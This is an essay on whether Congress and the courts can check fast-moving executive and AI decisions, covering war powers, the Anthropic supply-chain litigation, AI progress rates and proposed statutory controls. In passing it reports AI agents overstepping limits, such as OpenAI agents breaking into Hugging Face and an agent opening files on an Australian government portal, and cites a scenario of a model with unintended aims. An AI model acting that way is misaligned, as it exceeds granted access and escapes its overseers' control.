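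The delay was easier to justify because the government can refund a tax. But refunds do not always reach the people who bore the cost. Lee and Schonfeld report in *The Hill*'s courts newsletter that FedEx was suing the administration while FedEx's customers were taking legal action against the company. Trump also announced a new tariff under a different law on the day he lost, so the ruling ended his use of one power but not the tariff policy.

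Courts can rule on such cases even when they involve foreign policy. Three judges of the International Criminal Court sued on June 24 over sanctions that Trump had imposed under emergency powers. JNS's *International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions* reports that Judge Jesse Furman rejected part of their case in late November, holding that the president had the authority to issue the order.

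Two courts gave Anthropic, the maker of Claude, different answers when it challenged the Pentagon. The company would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump and Hegseth accused it of endangering national security, and the Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes, barring its products from defence work. Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on March 9, because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts.

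In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation after 17 days. In August she ruled for the company, finding that the government had wanted to punish it for its criticism. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says she made her order permanent.

In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation, and on September 25 it upheld the designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain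 risk*). Anthropic has since challenged the ruling.

The suits also drew out information. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment. But the Pentagon could remove Claude from its systems during the 200 days the Washington case took, and a later victory for Anthropic might not restore the contracts.

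### Who was hurt, and what a judge could still save

| Case | Counting from | First order against the government | Ruling by the highest court so far | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel mills, 1952 | The seizure | Day 21 | Day 55 | The owners got them back |
| Pentagon Papers, 1971 | The government's suit | Day 4 | Day 15 | The newspapers resumed publication |
| Bombing of Yugoslavia, 1999 | The first strikes | None | Day 331 | The bombing had stopped on day 78 |
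| Deportation flights, March 2025 | Publication of the president's order | Same day | Day 23 | The planes landed in El Salvador |
| Deportations from Texas, April 2025 | The detainees' suit | Day 3 | Day 3 | The buses turned back |
| Tariffs, 2025 | The April announcement | Day 56 | Day 324 | Importers could seek refunds |
| Anthropic in California, 2026 | The company's suit | Day 17 | About day 170 | The court blocked the designation |
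| Anthropic in Washington, 2026 | The company's suit | None | Day 200 | The designation stands |

Courts took anywhere from hours to months to rule, and in the fastest cases the judges knew that waiting would decide the matter. In those cases, a person, a newspaper or a company stood to lose something that American law protects, and an order could still prevent the loss. In the case of the March flights, the plaintiffs also stood to lose something the law protects and the judge acted quickly, but the planes did not turn back.

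Uses of force seldom produce such a plaintiff. The people in most danger are usually foreigners abroad, who are unlikely to get a hearing even when they have lost property. American soldiers have a better claim to standing, but their suits have failed too. In 1990 a judge accepted that a serviceman had standing to challenge his deployment to the Gulf, but dismissed the suit because it was premature and raised a political question. An Army captain challenged the war against the Islamic State in 2016 and lost, and his appeal became moot because he had left the Army.

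In Rozenshtein's scenario, nobody could have brought a case about the counterattack before 3:47 a.m. By 3:50, the people with the clearest injury would have been foreign officers whose air defences had just failed. An American court would almost certainly have turned them away, however long the attack had taken.

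## What if the fast-moving choices concern AI development itself?

Choices about AI development should be easier to check than strikes or cyberattacks. They happen at home, take weeks or months, and affect American companies that have money and lawyers and, unlike the foreign targets of an attack, can get a hearing in an American court. But AI may improve so quickly that by the time Congress passes a law about one set of systems, the president and a few companies will already have decided what happens to the next.

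The problem is most serious for a national AI project, in which leading AI companies and the national security agencies would develop the most capable systems together under executive direction. Nothing public suggests that a full project of this kind exists. Its directors would decide what to train, when to deploy it, who gets access and whether to slow down. The companies would be much less likely to sue the government because they would be its partners and could lose contracts and access to classified data. They would probably also pay for much of the computing, and Congress has less control over work it doesn't fund.

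### A decision made by letter

The executive branch can already decide who may use an AI model. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive about two of its models. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required it to cut off access for every foreign national, including those it employed. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure compliance.

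The letter gave no details of the security concern. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that officials described one limited way around Fable 5's safeguards, and only orally. Anthropic replied that the flaws it had seen were minor and that other public models could find them too. The Commerce Department lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce.

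National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, one of the most capable available. Congress did not vote on the directive, but it had already delegated wide powers over exports, presumably here through the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That act also exempts such decisions from the ordinary statute on judicial review of agencies. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, and Anthropic got a first order after 17 days in its dispute with the Pentagon. At that pace, a suit over the directive would have produced a ruling about when the controls ended.

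The directive could be undone, since customers got their access back. A mistaken approval would be harder to undo, because the recipients might already have copied the model.

The president has even more freedom over the government's own use of AI. DiNapoli points out that most current restrictions come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind the president. Whoever ran a national AI project under such rules could change them almost immediately.

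### How much can AI change between two defence bills?

Congress usually passes one large defence bill a year, and members attach other measures to it because it nearly always becomes law. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, compared the versions passed by the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee by mid-October. A measure that misses the final text often has to wait a year. This happened to the Gain AI Act, which would have given American companies the chance to buy advanced AI chips before they could be sold to China. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes how Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, lobbied with White House support to remove it from last year's bill.

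Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time doubles every 4.7 months. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), put the doubling time for task length at roughly four months. At Anthropic's rate, task length doubles three times in the twelve months between one defence bill and the next. If a model could do a one-hour task when the first bill passed, its successor could do an eight-hour task when the second passed.

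The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR, a research group that measures these task lengths, found in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that they had doubled every 89 days since 2024. It had earlier estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

| Doubling time | Growth over one year | Growth over a two-year Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | About 17 times | About 295 times |
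| Four months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 4.7 months | About 6 times | About 34 times |
| Seven months | About 3 times | About 11 times |

Nobody can check the larger numbers in this table against current models. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length, and in the spring of 2026 it put one Anthropic model at 16 hours or more. Projecting another eightfold increase from there goes beyond what METR can reliably measure. Most of the tasks also involve software, so the growth may not carry over to the military or scientific work that Congress would worry about most.

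Faster growth in AI capabilities does not necessarily speed up government decisions. If the length of tasks that models can do doubled every two months instead of every four, Commerce Department officials would not necessarily write a letter any sooner. Rapid growth mainly shortens the useful life of a narrowly written law. A statute that applied only to models able to do eight-hour tasks might cover a handful of systems when a member of Congress drafted it and nearly all systems a year later.

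### MacAskill and Moorhouse on compressed decisions

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the cognitive work done by AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive work. They argue that once AI contributes about as much as people do, a century of technological progress could happen in a decade, and difficult choices would arrive in rapid succession.

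They illustrate this by imagining the last hundred years at ten times the speed. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to a much riskier course.

Human thought and institutional schedules would keep roughly their old pace while other things sped up, which the paper calls "asymmetric acceleration". If everything sped up equally, history would run faster with the same results. The paper compares the mismatch to living through the last century's changes while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Its example of a rigid schedule is the American drug regulator, which had to announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. The meeting on one Covid vaccine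 took place almost a month after the trial results came out.

This is a good argument that decisions would get worse, but it does not by itself show that power would move from Congress to the president. Presidents also think at human speed, and they too would have to choose in 20 minutes. The drug regulator example also involves a legal waiting period, like the Senate's 10 days, and Congress can shorten those. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers might help a lot, and that progress would be slower in fields that need expensive experiments.

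In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) hypothesise that the president would gain. The largest source of wealth today, they argue, is human skill, which is spread among millions of people who can refuse to cooperate. Data centres and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are much easier for one institution to control. The executive is also better placed to use them, for much the reason Hamilton gave. They concede that the government adopts software slowly and that AI has yet to transform the executive branch.

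### Congress in the "AI 2027" scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a detailed scenario of how such a project might go. It is useful because its authors had to decide, month by month, who knew what, though it provides no evidence about how Congress would behave.

In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to automate its own research during 2027. Only its leaders and staff, a small circle of officials and some Chinese spies know how capable the newest systems are. Congress gets involved in October, after a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that the latest model has aims its developers did not intend. Members issue subpoenas, and the witnesses testify badly. But a new committee of company and government representatives decides whether to keep using the model or slow down, and the story has a different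 ending for each choice.

The fictional Congress responds late mainly because nobody told it what was happening. The race with China makes the officials reluctant to pause, but members could have held hearings in the spring had they known what to ask about. Leaks are also an unreliable safeguard. O'Keefe and colleagues note that many real scandals came to light only because an employee spoke up, and that engineers will build the government's AI systems to keep secrets. If such systems replaced most of the staff of a project like OpenBrain's, very few people might be left to leak a memo.

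### Who acted in autumn 2026

The executive branch took three large steps on AI within ten days, and none needed a vote. On September 25, after President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the administration announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Four days later, Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary, and Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, says it creates no legally binding rules. On October 4, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Fortune, *Trump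 names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

Agencies then built on these steps. A memo of October 13 set up a Justice Department task force to coordinate enforcement and deal with Clayton's group, but the department did not announce the task force until November 5, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. On December 3, officials met the companies to agree on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring model safety by December 31 and minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31.

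The auditors should be in place three days before the new Congress's term begins on January 3. Congress could still replace the voluntary accord with a statute, and members might find it easier to write one for companies that had already hired auditors.

Congress has legislated since September, but on electricity and construction rather than AI development itself. On December 3 Trump signed a bill to speed up federal permits. Neenan (2026), in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*, describes it as a rare bipartisan law. New data centres must plan to pay for any extra power demand or build their own supply. The law also shortens the time for challenging projects on environmental grounds, limits who can sue and makes it harder for courts to block construction. Congress thus helped AI companies build faster while weakening a judicial check.

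The bill also moved quickly. It appears to be the one senators introduced in September and advanced by 73 to 25 on November 9, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If so, it became law in three months or less, which is less time than one doubling takes on the four-month trend.

Congress may limit chip sales to China. Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the defence package, although both chambers still had to pass it. A year of argument had not secured that agreement, but a November scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence helped the proposals gain support within weeks.

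There was no public sign by then of a federal law on how companies train, test or release frontier models. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in June. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, was still reworking it in November and might go ahead without Obernolte. Any bill that does not pass before January 3 will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

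Members of Congress disagree about real questions, such as whether a federal law should override stricter state laws, and these disputes would take time even if AI weren't advancing. The incoming Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a veto takes 290 and 67 votes if every member votes. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* predicts that the threat of a veto will stop the more aggressive proposals.

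Even if the FRONTIER Act passed, the fastest decisions would stay with the executive. As introduced, it would let the secretary of commerce issue an "emergency order" restricting a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". Congress would again be delegating power in advance, on a condition about as vague as the "unusual and exigent" circumstances of the banking statutes. Officials may need such a power, because a dangerous model could do harm before Congress met. But the Cato Institute fears officials would use it against companies they dislike, and cites the administration's treatment of Anthropic.

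### States and companies

State legislatures face the same technology with fewer staff, but several, including those of Illinois and New York, have passed AI laws while Congress was still negotiating. New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Lau and colleagues expect that states may continue to move faster than Congress, partly because Democrats won full control of six more states in November.

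The New York example also shows that even a successful law can take a long time. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, the governor signed it that December after negotiating changes, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. On the four-month doubling trend, task lengths would have grown about 25-fold in the 18 and a half months between passage and the effective date. A duty to report incidents is still useful after such growth, and probably more useful. But state laws would do less about a national AI project, because states generally cannot regulate federal agencies.

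The companies have shown that they can slow down when they choose. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) described a two-week pause in some training of its latest models after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In late September, OpenAI stopped more training and other work, and Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped a release planned for October. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

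On the four-month trend, a company that stops for two weeks gives up about 8 per cent of growth in task length. This small loss weakens the claim that the country cannot wait for a hearing or a short debate, but it does not show that anyone would accept a year's delay while Congress wrote a statute. OpenAI and Anthropic also chose when to pause and resume, and their pauses mostly followed incidents, so these were after-the-fact checks too. The shelved release is the better example because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the public could use the model.

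In one Australian case, most of the time between an AI agent's action and a parliamentary hearing passed before the government was told. An OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian government portal on June 18, 2026. The government was not told until September 10, 12 weeks later, and the hearing followed on October 6, less than four weeks after that.

| Stage | Days | Share of the delay |
|---|---|---|
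| From the agent's act to the government's learning of it | 84 | 76 per cent |
| From then to the hearing | 26 | 24 per cent |
| Total | 110 | 100 per cent |

The agent probably needed seconds or minutes to open the files, but these dates would have changed little if it had taken all day. Some of the 84 days may have been spent working out what had happened, which is harder when a company runs many agents at once. Parliament then took 26 days to hold a hearing. If the government had learned of the act the next day and Parliament had taken just as long, the hearing would have been on July 15.

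## What would let Congress and the courts act before the decision?

Even a hearing on July 15 would have come almost four weeks after the agent opened the files. To influence an action this fast, a legislature has to settle the rules, the funding or the default beforehand. Scholars and members of Congress have proposed many ways to do this, and four questions help judge them. Does the control take effect before the action? Could Congress enact it over a veto? Does it depend on the executive branch to report its own conduct? Can anyone enforce it against officials who don't want to comply?

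The president's veto rules out the most reforms. President Trump vetoed both war powers resolutions that Congress passed in his first term, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The advocacy group Protect Democracy, in *The Bipartisan and Bicameral Congressional Push to Rebalance National Security Powers*, counts nine bipartisan attempts in 2019 and 2020 to overrule him on wars, arms sales and emergencies, all of which he vetoed. The majorities that take over in January will be too small to override him, so a general reform would have to be attached to a bill he needs or wait for a successor who wants it.

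The War Powers Resolution became law over President Nixon's veto, but Nixon was unusually weak at the time. Congress overrode him 18 days after he had the Watergate special prosecutor dismissed. A Congress facing a stronger president could pass a reform that takes effect when the next presidential term begins, in January 2029. Members of both parties may find it easier to limit a president before they know who it will be, and the sitting president would have less reason to object.

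### Rules written before the emergency

Deeks proposes a framework statute, a law that sets standing procedures for a whole field. As Patel summarises it, the statute would restrict the use of high-risk national security AI and keep AI out of nuclear command and control. It would also require reports like those for covert action, require notice of certain AI decisions following the model of the War Powers Resolution, and create a joint congressional committee on AI.

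The law on covert action is the better of the two models because part of it applies before the action. A president must sign a written finding that a covert action is necessary, and since 1991 the law has barred findings that approve something already done. Congress added that bar after the Iran-Contra affair, in which President Reagan signed a finding to cover an arms shipment that had already taken place. The rule gives Congress no vote, but it requires a named person to decide. A similar rule for AI could require the president to sign before anyone switches on a system's ability to attack, so that no official could later claim the software made the decision.

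Notice is the weaker part because, as Patel objected, it suits separate acts better than systems that run constantly. If a system made one decision an hour and each required notice, a committee would receive 720 notices a month and soon stop reading them. Congress could ask for notice only of certain events, such as a death, the first use against a new country, or a change in what the system may do without approval. Patel also doubts that members and their staff have the expertise to judge the notices, and asks whether they would need case studies or simulations to understand them.

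Congress could instead approve the AI system itself. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress should have to approve individual AI systems before agencies use them for certain functions, and how it could make an informed judgement of their safety. Approving systems one at a time looks unworkable, because an agency that replaced its software every 30 days would need 12 votes a year for each product. Congress could manage approval by class, with one rule for software that intercepts incoming missiles, another for software that blocks network connections, and a much stricter one for software that damages foreign networks.

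Surveillance law offers a partial precedent. Under Section 702, the government spied on nearly 300,000 foreign targets abroad in 2024 without a court order for each. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, periodically reviews the programme's ground rules. Patel suggests that these reviews could also cover the programme's use of AI. She thinks the court might not demand a system's training data and error rates on its own, but Congress could require agencies to disclose them. Reviewing ground rules suits a system that never stops, so it partly addresses her objection to notice.

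With class approval, Congress risks giving away more than it gains. A president who lets software attack a foreign network today acts on disputed authority, but a carelessly written statute would give him Congress's authority to do it. Presidents stretched the 2001 authorisation of force over two decades, and they could stretch this statute too. An expiry date would help, because the president would have to ask Congress to renew the approval. Even with an expiry date, class approval is reasonable for interceptors, but for software that attacks it is reasonable only if the statute also requires the president to approve each attack personally.

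Nuclear launch is politically the easiest case, since hardly anyone in Washington argues for letting a machine decide. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision sets no penalty and withholds no money. It also concerns how the decision is carried out, so software may still shape the warning and advice that a president has ten minutes or less to act on.

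Senator Markey, Representative Lieu and others had proposed a firmer rule in 2023. Their bill would have barred spending on any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but it did not pass. Deeks's proposed ban on AI in nuclear command and control is broader, and might be too broad if it stopped officers from using software to cross-check a suspect warning. All these rules address machines that launch by themselves, so they would not constrain a president who orders a first strike alone.

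The annual defence bill is the natural place to turn the 2025 policy into a binding rule, but other disputes can hold it up. In July 2026 the House passed its version of the current bill, while Senate Democrats blocked debate because of the Iran war, according to Common Dreams' *As Trump Renews Assault on Iran, Dems Prepare Another War Powers Resolution*.

### Making silence end a war

The most ambitious war powers reform changes what happens when Congress does nothing. Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders introduced it in the U.S. Senate's *National Security Powers Act of 2021*, and a group in the House introduced a close companion, the National Security Reforms and Accountability Act. Both would cut off money automatically for hostilities that Congress had not authorised. The effect on who needs a majority works like this:

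1. Today the money for the armed forces is already in the defence budget, and a president can spend it on an unauthorised war until somebody stops him.
2. To stop him by law over a veto, opponents need 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. He can therefore continue with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators.
3. With an automatic cut-off, the money stops on a set day unless Congress has authorised the war. Nobody has to vote for it to stop.
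4. To continue, the president needs a new law, so he must win a majority in both chambers.
5. Opponents can end the war by denying him a majority in either one, which takes 218 representatives or 51 senators.

The veto drops out because the president is now the one asking for a bill.

The War Powers Resolution has a default too, and presidents avoided it by denying that the 60-day clock had started. A funding cut-off adds the threat of prosecution for individual officials. In its July article on ending the Iran war, Just Security points to the Anti-Deficiency Act, which makes it illegal to spend more than Congress has appropriated for a purpose. A budget officer might hesitate to approve such spending, but federal prosecutors answer to the same president and have apparently never charged anyone under the act.

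A default also needs a definition of hostilities that lawyers cannot easily avoid. The Senate bill defines them as any use of lethal or potentially lethal force by or against American forces, "irrespective of the domain" and whether or not it is remote or intermittent. That would cover the boat strikes and the tanker escorts, and Protect Democracy says it would undoubtedly have covered Libya.

The bill is less certain to cover the counterattack at 3:47 a.m. Malware that only switched off a radar might not count as potentially lethal force, but destabilizing power grids, as in Rozenshtein's scenario, probably would, since hospitals depend on them. The bill also defines American forces as "individuals", including those who use lethal force in cyberspace. A government lawyer could argue that no individual used force if the software chose the target and released the malware itself. Congress could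 close this gap by adding a few words to cover systems that act under those individuals' authority.

The bill deals with urgency more carefully than the 1973 law does. A president would need a vote before entering hostilities, except to meet a sudden attack or a concrete, specific and immediate threat of one. Even then, he could skip the vote only if giving Congress enough information to decide within 72 hours would prevent an effective defence. Responding to a missile launch would easily pass that test, but the February attack on Iran would not, because it followed months of planning.

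After acting in such an emergency, the president would have to inform Congress within 48 hours, ask for authority within seven days, and stop after 20 days if Congress had not granted it. He could take up to ten more days to withdraw safely. He would not have to ask for authority if he certified that the operation was over and that he did not intend to resume it. A two-day strike that a president called defensive would therefore never come to a vote.

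A Just Security article proposes shortening the 20 days further. It argues that less than a week would be enough for real defence, since Congress declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor. A shorter limit might also discourage presidents from placing troops in danger and then claiming self-defence, as William Barr proposed to President George H. W. Bush before the Gulf War. But a shorter limit would not affect the many operations that end within two days.

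In the Iran war, the 20 days would have run out on March 20, while the main bombing was still going on. The Republican majorities might well have authorised the war, since both chambers had narrowly refused to stop it in its first week, but they would have had to vote for it openly. By June, when the House had turned against the war, the president would probably have struggled to get a renewal.

One serious objection is that forces in the field cannot leave overnight. The Democratic Congress that wanted to end the Iraq war nearly 20 years ago realised that it would need a lengthy drawdown (Fox News, 2026). Another is that an administration can continue most of a war under an exception for protecting Americans if it calls every strike defensive. Congress made such exceptions when it cut off money for operations in Somalia and Rwanda in 1994, and they are humane and probably unavoidable.

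Sceptics also fear that the executive branch would treat the reform as permission. Its lawyers have already used the 60-day clock as evidence that Congress accepts some unilateral force, and they could read a 20-day emergency window as approval for 20 days of it. Or the president might ignore the law. *If Congress Can No Longer Stop an Unauthorized War* (2026), an opinion article in Common Dreams, quotes Secretary of State Rubio calling the present statute "unconstitutional, 100%" and says the administration claims to follow it only as a courtesy. Better definitions would not restrain an administration with that attitude, but the funding rule might, because the Constitution's ban on spending without an appropriation is much harder to dismiss than a deadline.

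### Refusing the money

Neither of the 2021 bills has received a vote, according to Just Security's *Iran, War Powers, and the Power of the Purse* (2026). The Iran war prompted narrower bills. In April Representative Val Hoyle introduced the No WAR Act, which would bar money for the war from reconciliation bills unless Congress had authorised the fighting. Reconciliation bills are budget bills that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Common Dreams' *New Bill Aims to Stop GOP From Funding Trump's Iran War* (2026) reports that the Republican chairman of the House Budget Committee had suggested putting at least $100 billion for the war into one.

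In July Representative Larson introduced the No Funds for Illegal Wars Act. According to *House Democrat Unveils Bill to Cut Off Funding for Trump’s Iran War* (Office of Rep. John Larson, 2026), the act would end funding for the Iran war and stop any future president from waging war without explicit approval. Both bills would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

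Congress can refuse a request for money without passing anything. Just Security's article, written in the first week of the war, points out that extra war funding normally takes 60 votes in the Senate, and that 47 senators had just voted to end the war. Those 47 could block the money. Republicans could have tried to avoid the 60-vote requirement through reconciliation, but that option ends in January, when the Democrats take both chambers.

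However, refusing to fund a war works slowly, so it is a good way to shorten one but a poor way to prevent it. The Pentagon could cover the estimated $11 billion cost of the war's first four days from its regular budget, which Congress had approved a few weeks earlier. By the time an administration has to ask for more, the war is under way and members are deciding whether to fund troops in danger.

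Congress used its control of funding to end the bombing of Cambodia in 1973, but bargaining with Nixon delayed the end. Nixon vetoed a bill that would have stopped the bombing at once. With a government shutdown approaching, he and Congress compromised on a cut-off date of August 15, and Cambodians suffered about six more weeks of bombing after he signed the law.

Providing money carries a legal risk as well. The Office of Legal Counsel treated the Kosovo funding as authorisation, and a bill that replaced munitions used against Iran might be read the same way. Katherine Ebright of the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, says in TPM's *The One Real Lever Congress Has to Stop Trump’s Iran War* (2026) that the Supreme Court has never settled whether appropriations can count as authorisation. Members who vote to replace the munitions would be wise to state in the bill that they are not approving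 the war, although a similar sentence in the 1973 law did not stop the Office from treating the Kosovo funding as approval.

### Act first, then ask a judge

Surveillance law already has a procedure for officials who cannot wait for a court order. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the attorney general may approve emergency wiretapping without one if he tells a judge at the time and applies for an order within seven days. If the court has not granted one by then, the surveillance must stop. If the judge refuses, the government generally may not use what it collected, except where someone's life or safety is at risk.

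This is close to what critics of the speed argument would like to see elsewhere. The official can act in minutes, a judge rules within days, and the surveillance ends unless the judge approves it. It has two known weaknesses. The deadline has grown from 24 hours in 1978 to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008, so a short deadline may be lengthened over time. And the judge usually hears only from the government. Judges approved all four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign, but in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in them.

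For a military strike, the harder problem is the penalty. A judge can forbid the use of a recording but can't undo a strike. The model works better for a system that will act again. Suppose Congress provided that any software that attacked a foreign network without a person's approval would immediately lose the power to do so again until a judge had reviewed the first attack. If the software made one such decision an hour, a seven-day review would end after 168 decisions without the suspension, but after only one with it.

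The suspension would come only after the first attack, which might be the most consequential one. An adversary could also provoke a minor counterattack to get the system switched off. The suspension would therefore have to let the software keep blocking intrusions and let people order attacks themselves.

The House version of the 2021 reform would speed up review by the ordinary courts. Dayton and Newland (2021), in *Enforcement Provisions in New National Security Reforms Packages*, explain that it would let either chamber sue any executive official, including the president, for breaking the reform's limits on the use of force. Three judges would have to rule within 30 days, and the losing side would have ten days to appeal directly to the Supreme Court.

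Even this quick timetable would have produced a ruling too late for the first bombing in the Iran war. If the House had voted to sue on March 25, five days after a 20-day limit ran out, the judges would have had to rule by April 24, 17 days after the main bombing stopped. That was well before the bombing resumed in July, so the ruling could still have mattered a good deal. But the House did not turn against the war until June, and no court timetable could have made it sue sooner.

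Standing is less of an obstacle for a chamber than for its members. Dayton and Newland cite decisions from 1976 to 2020 in which judges in Washington let the House, or a committee acting for it, go to court over its own powers. But in *Virginia House of Delegates v. Bethune-Hill* (2019), the Supreme Court held that one chamber of a state legislature could not appeal on its own. Dayton and Newland read that ruling as limited to Virginia's law and are confident that the House bill would survive. Lower-court decisions support their view well, but the Supreme Court has been stricter about lawsuits between the branches, and a statute cannot give standing to a plaintiff who lacks it under the Constitution.

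Dayton and Newland also noticed that a majority could vote to sue against its leaders' wishes, but the chamber's lawyers answer to those leaders. The Iran war later exposed this flaw. In 2026 the House voted against the war while its Speaker supported it, so his appointee would have run the case. Dayton and Newland would let the member who wrote the resolution run it instead. They would also have the three judges chosen at random, so that a partisan chief judge could not pick the panel.

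Dohrman (2026) objects that courts lack the military expertise and political accountability to decide such disputes. The objection is weak when the dispute is about dates and votes, because a judge needs no training in strategy to see that 20 days have passed without an authorising law. It is much stronger when the president says he acted against an immediate threat. Testing that claim may require intelligence that a judge cannot easily assess, so presidents would soon learn to rely on the claim.

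### Limits built into the software

All the controls so far depend on people who are slower than the machine. O'Keefe and other co-authors have argued for "law-following AI", AI agents that refuse to break the law even when the person they work for tells them to. In their piece on the executive branch, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government systems could comply automatically with court orders and congressional subpoenas, and whether military AI should have legal limits that a commander could not easily override.

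Their reason is that obedient software would remove an old safeguard. A soldier or civil servant may refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of later prosecution. Software has neither motive unless its designers build in something that works the same way. A limit in the software also applies in the same milliseconds as the decision, which is faster than any committee or court can act.

Building legal limits into an AI system works best for rules that everyone reads the same way, such as "Do not attack outside this list of networks." People can disagree about what "do not start hostilities" forbids. If the executive branch had supplied the system's legal guidance, that guidance would have included the Office of Legal Counsel's view that the boat strikes were not hostilities, and the system would have fired. Court orders raise the same difficulty, since the government argued that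 Judge Boasberg's order did not cover the deportation flights.

Someone must also check that the software actually contains the limits. O'Keefe and colleagues ask how Congress could be sure that a purchased system had no hidden back door, and whether an enemy could exploit its limits. An enemy who knew that American software would not fire near a hospital might broadcast false signals that marked every missile battery as a hospital. The executive branch may not want the limits, as its dispute with Anthropic showed. Congress could require them in any military AI the government buys, which would be more durable than a term in one company's contract.

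A simpler limit is a pause. Congress could require software to wait a fixed time, or for a second officer's consent, before it does anything to a foreign network beyond blocking it. American stock exchanges already halt all trading for 15 minutes if the market falls 7 per cent in a day, so that people can find out what is happening before their programs trade again. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly ask when slow human decision-making inside the bureaucracy protects liberty.

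But during an actual attack, a pause can cost lives. An anti-ship missile can travel three kilometres in ten seconds, and a ship's gun may have little more time than that to stop it. The length of the pause should therefore depend on where the software acts. Software that destroys an incoming missile should not wait at all, while software that acts inside another country usually can. The hard cases fall between these, such as a strike on a battery that is about to fire again from foreign soil.

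Logs come too late to stop a strike, but several other controls depend on them. For each target, a system could store the data it used, its version, any warnings it gave, who approved the strike and how long that person looked. With such a log, investigators of the Minab strike would have known from the start whether anyone opened the alert about old records. They could also have checked the official claim that people reviewed every target.

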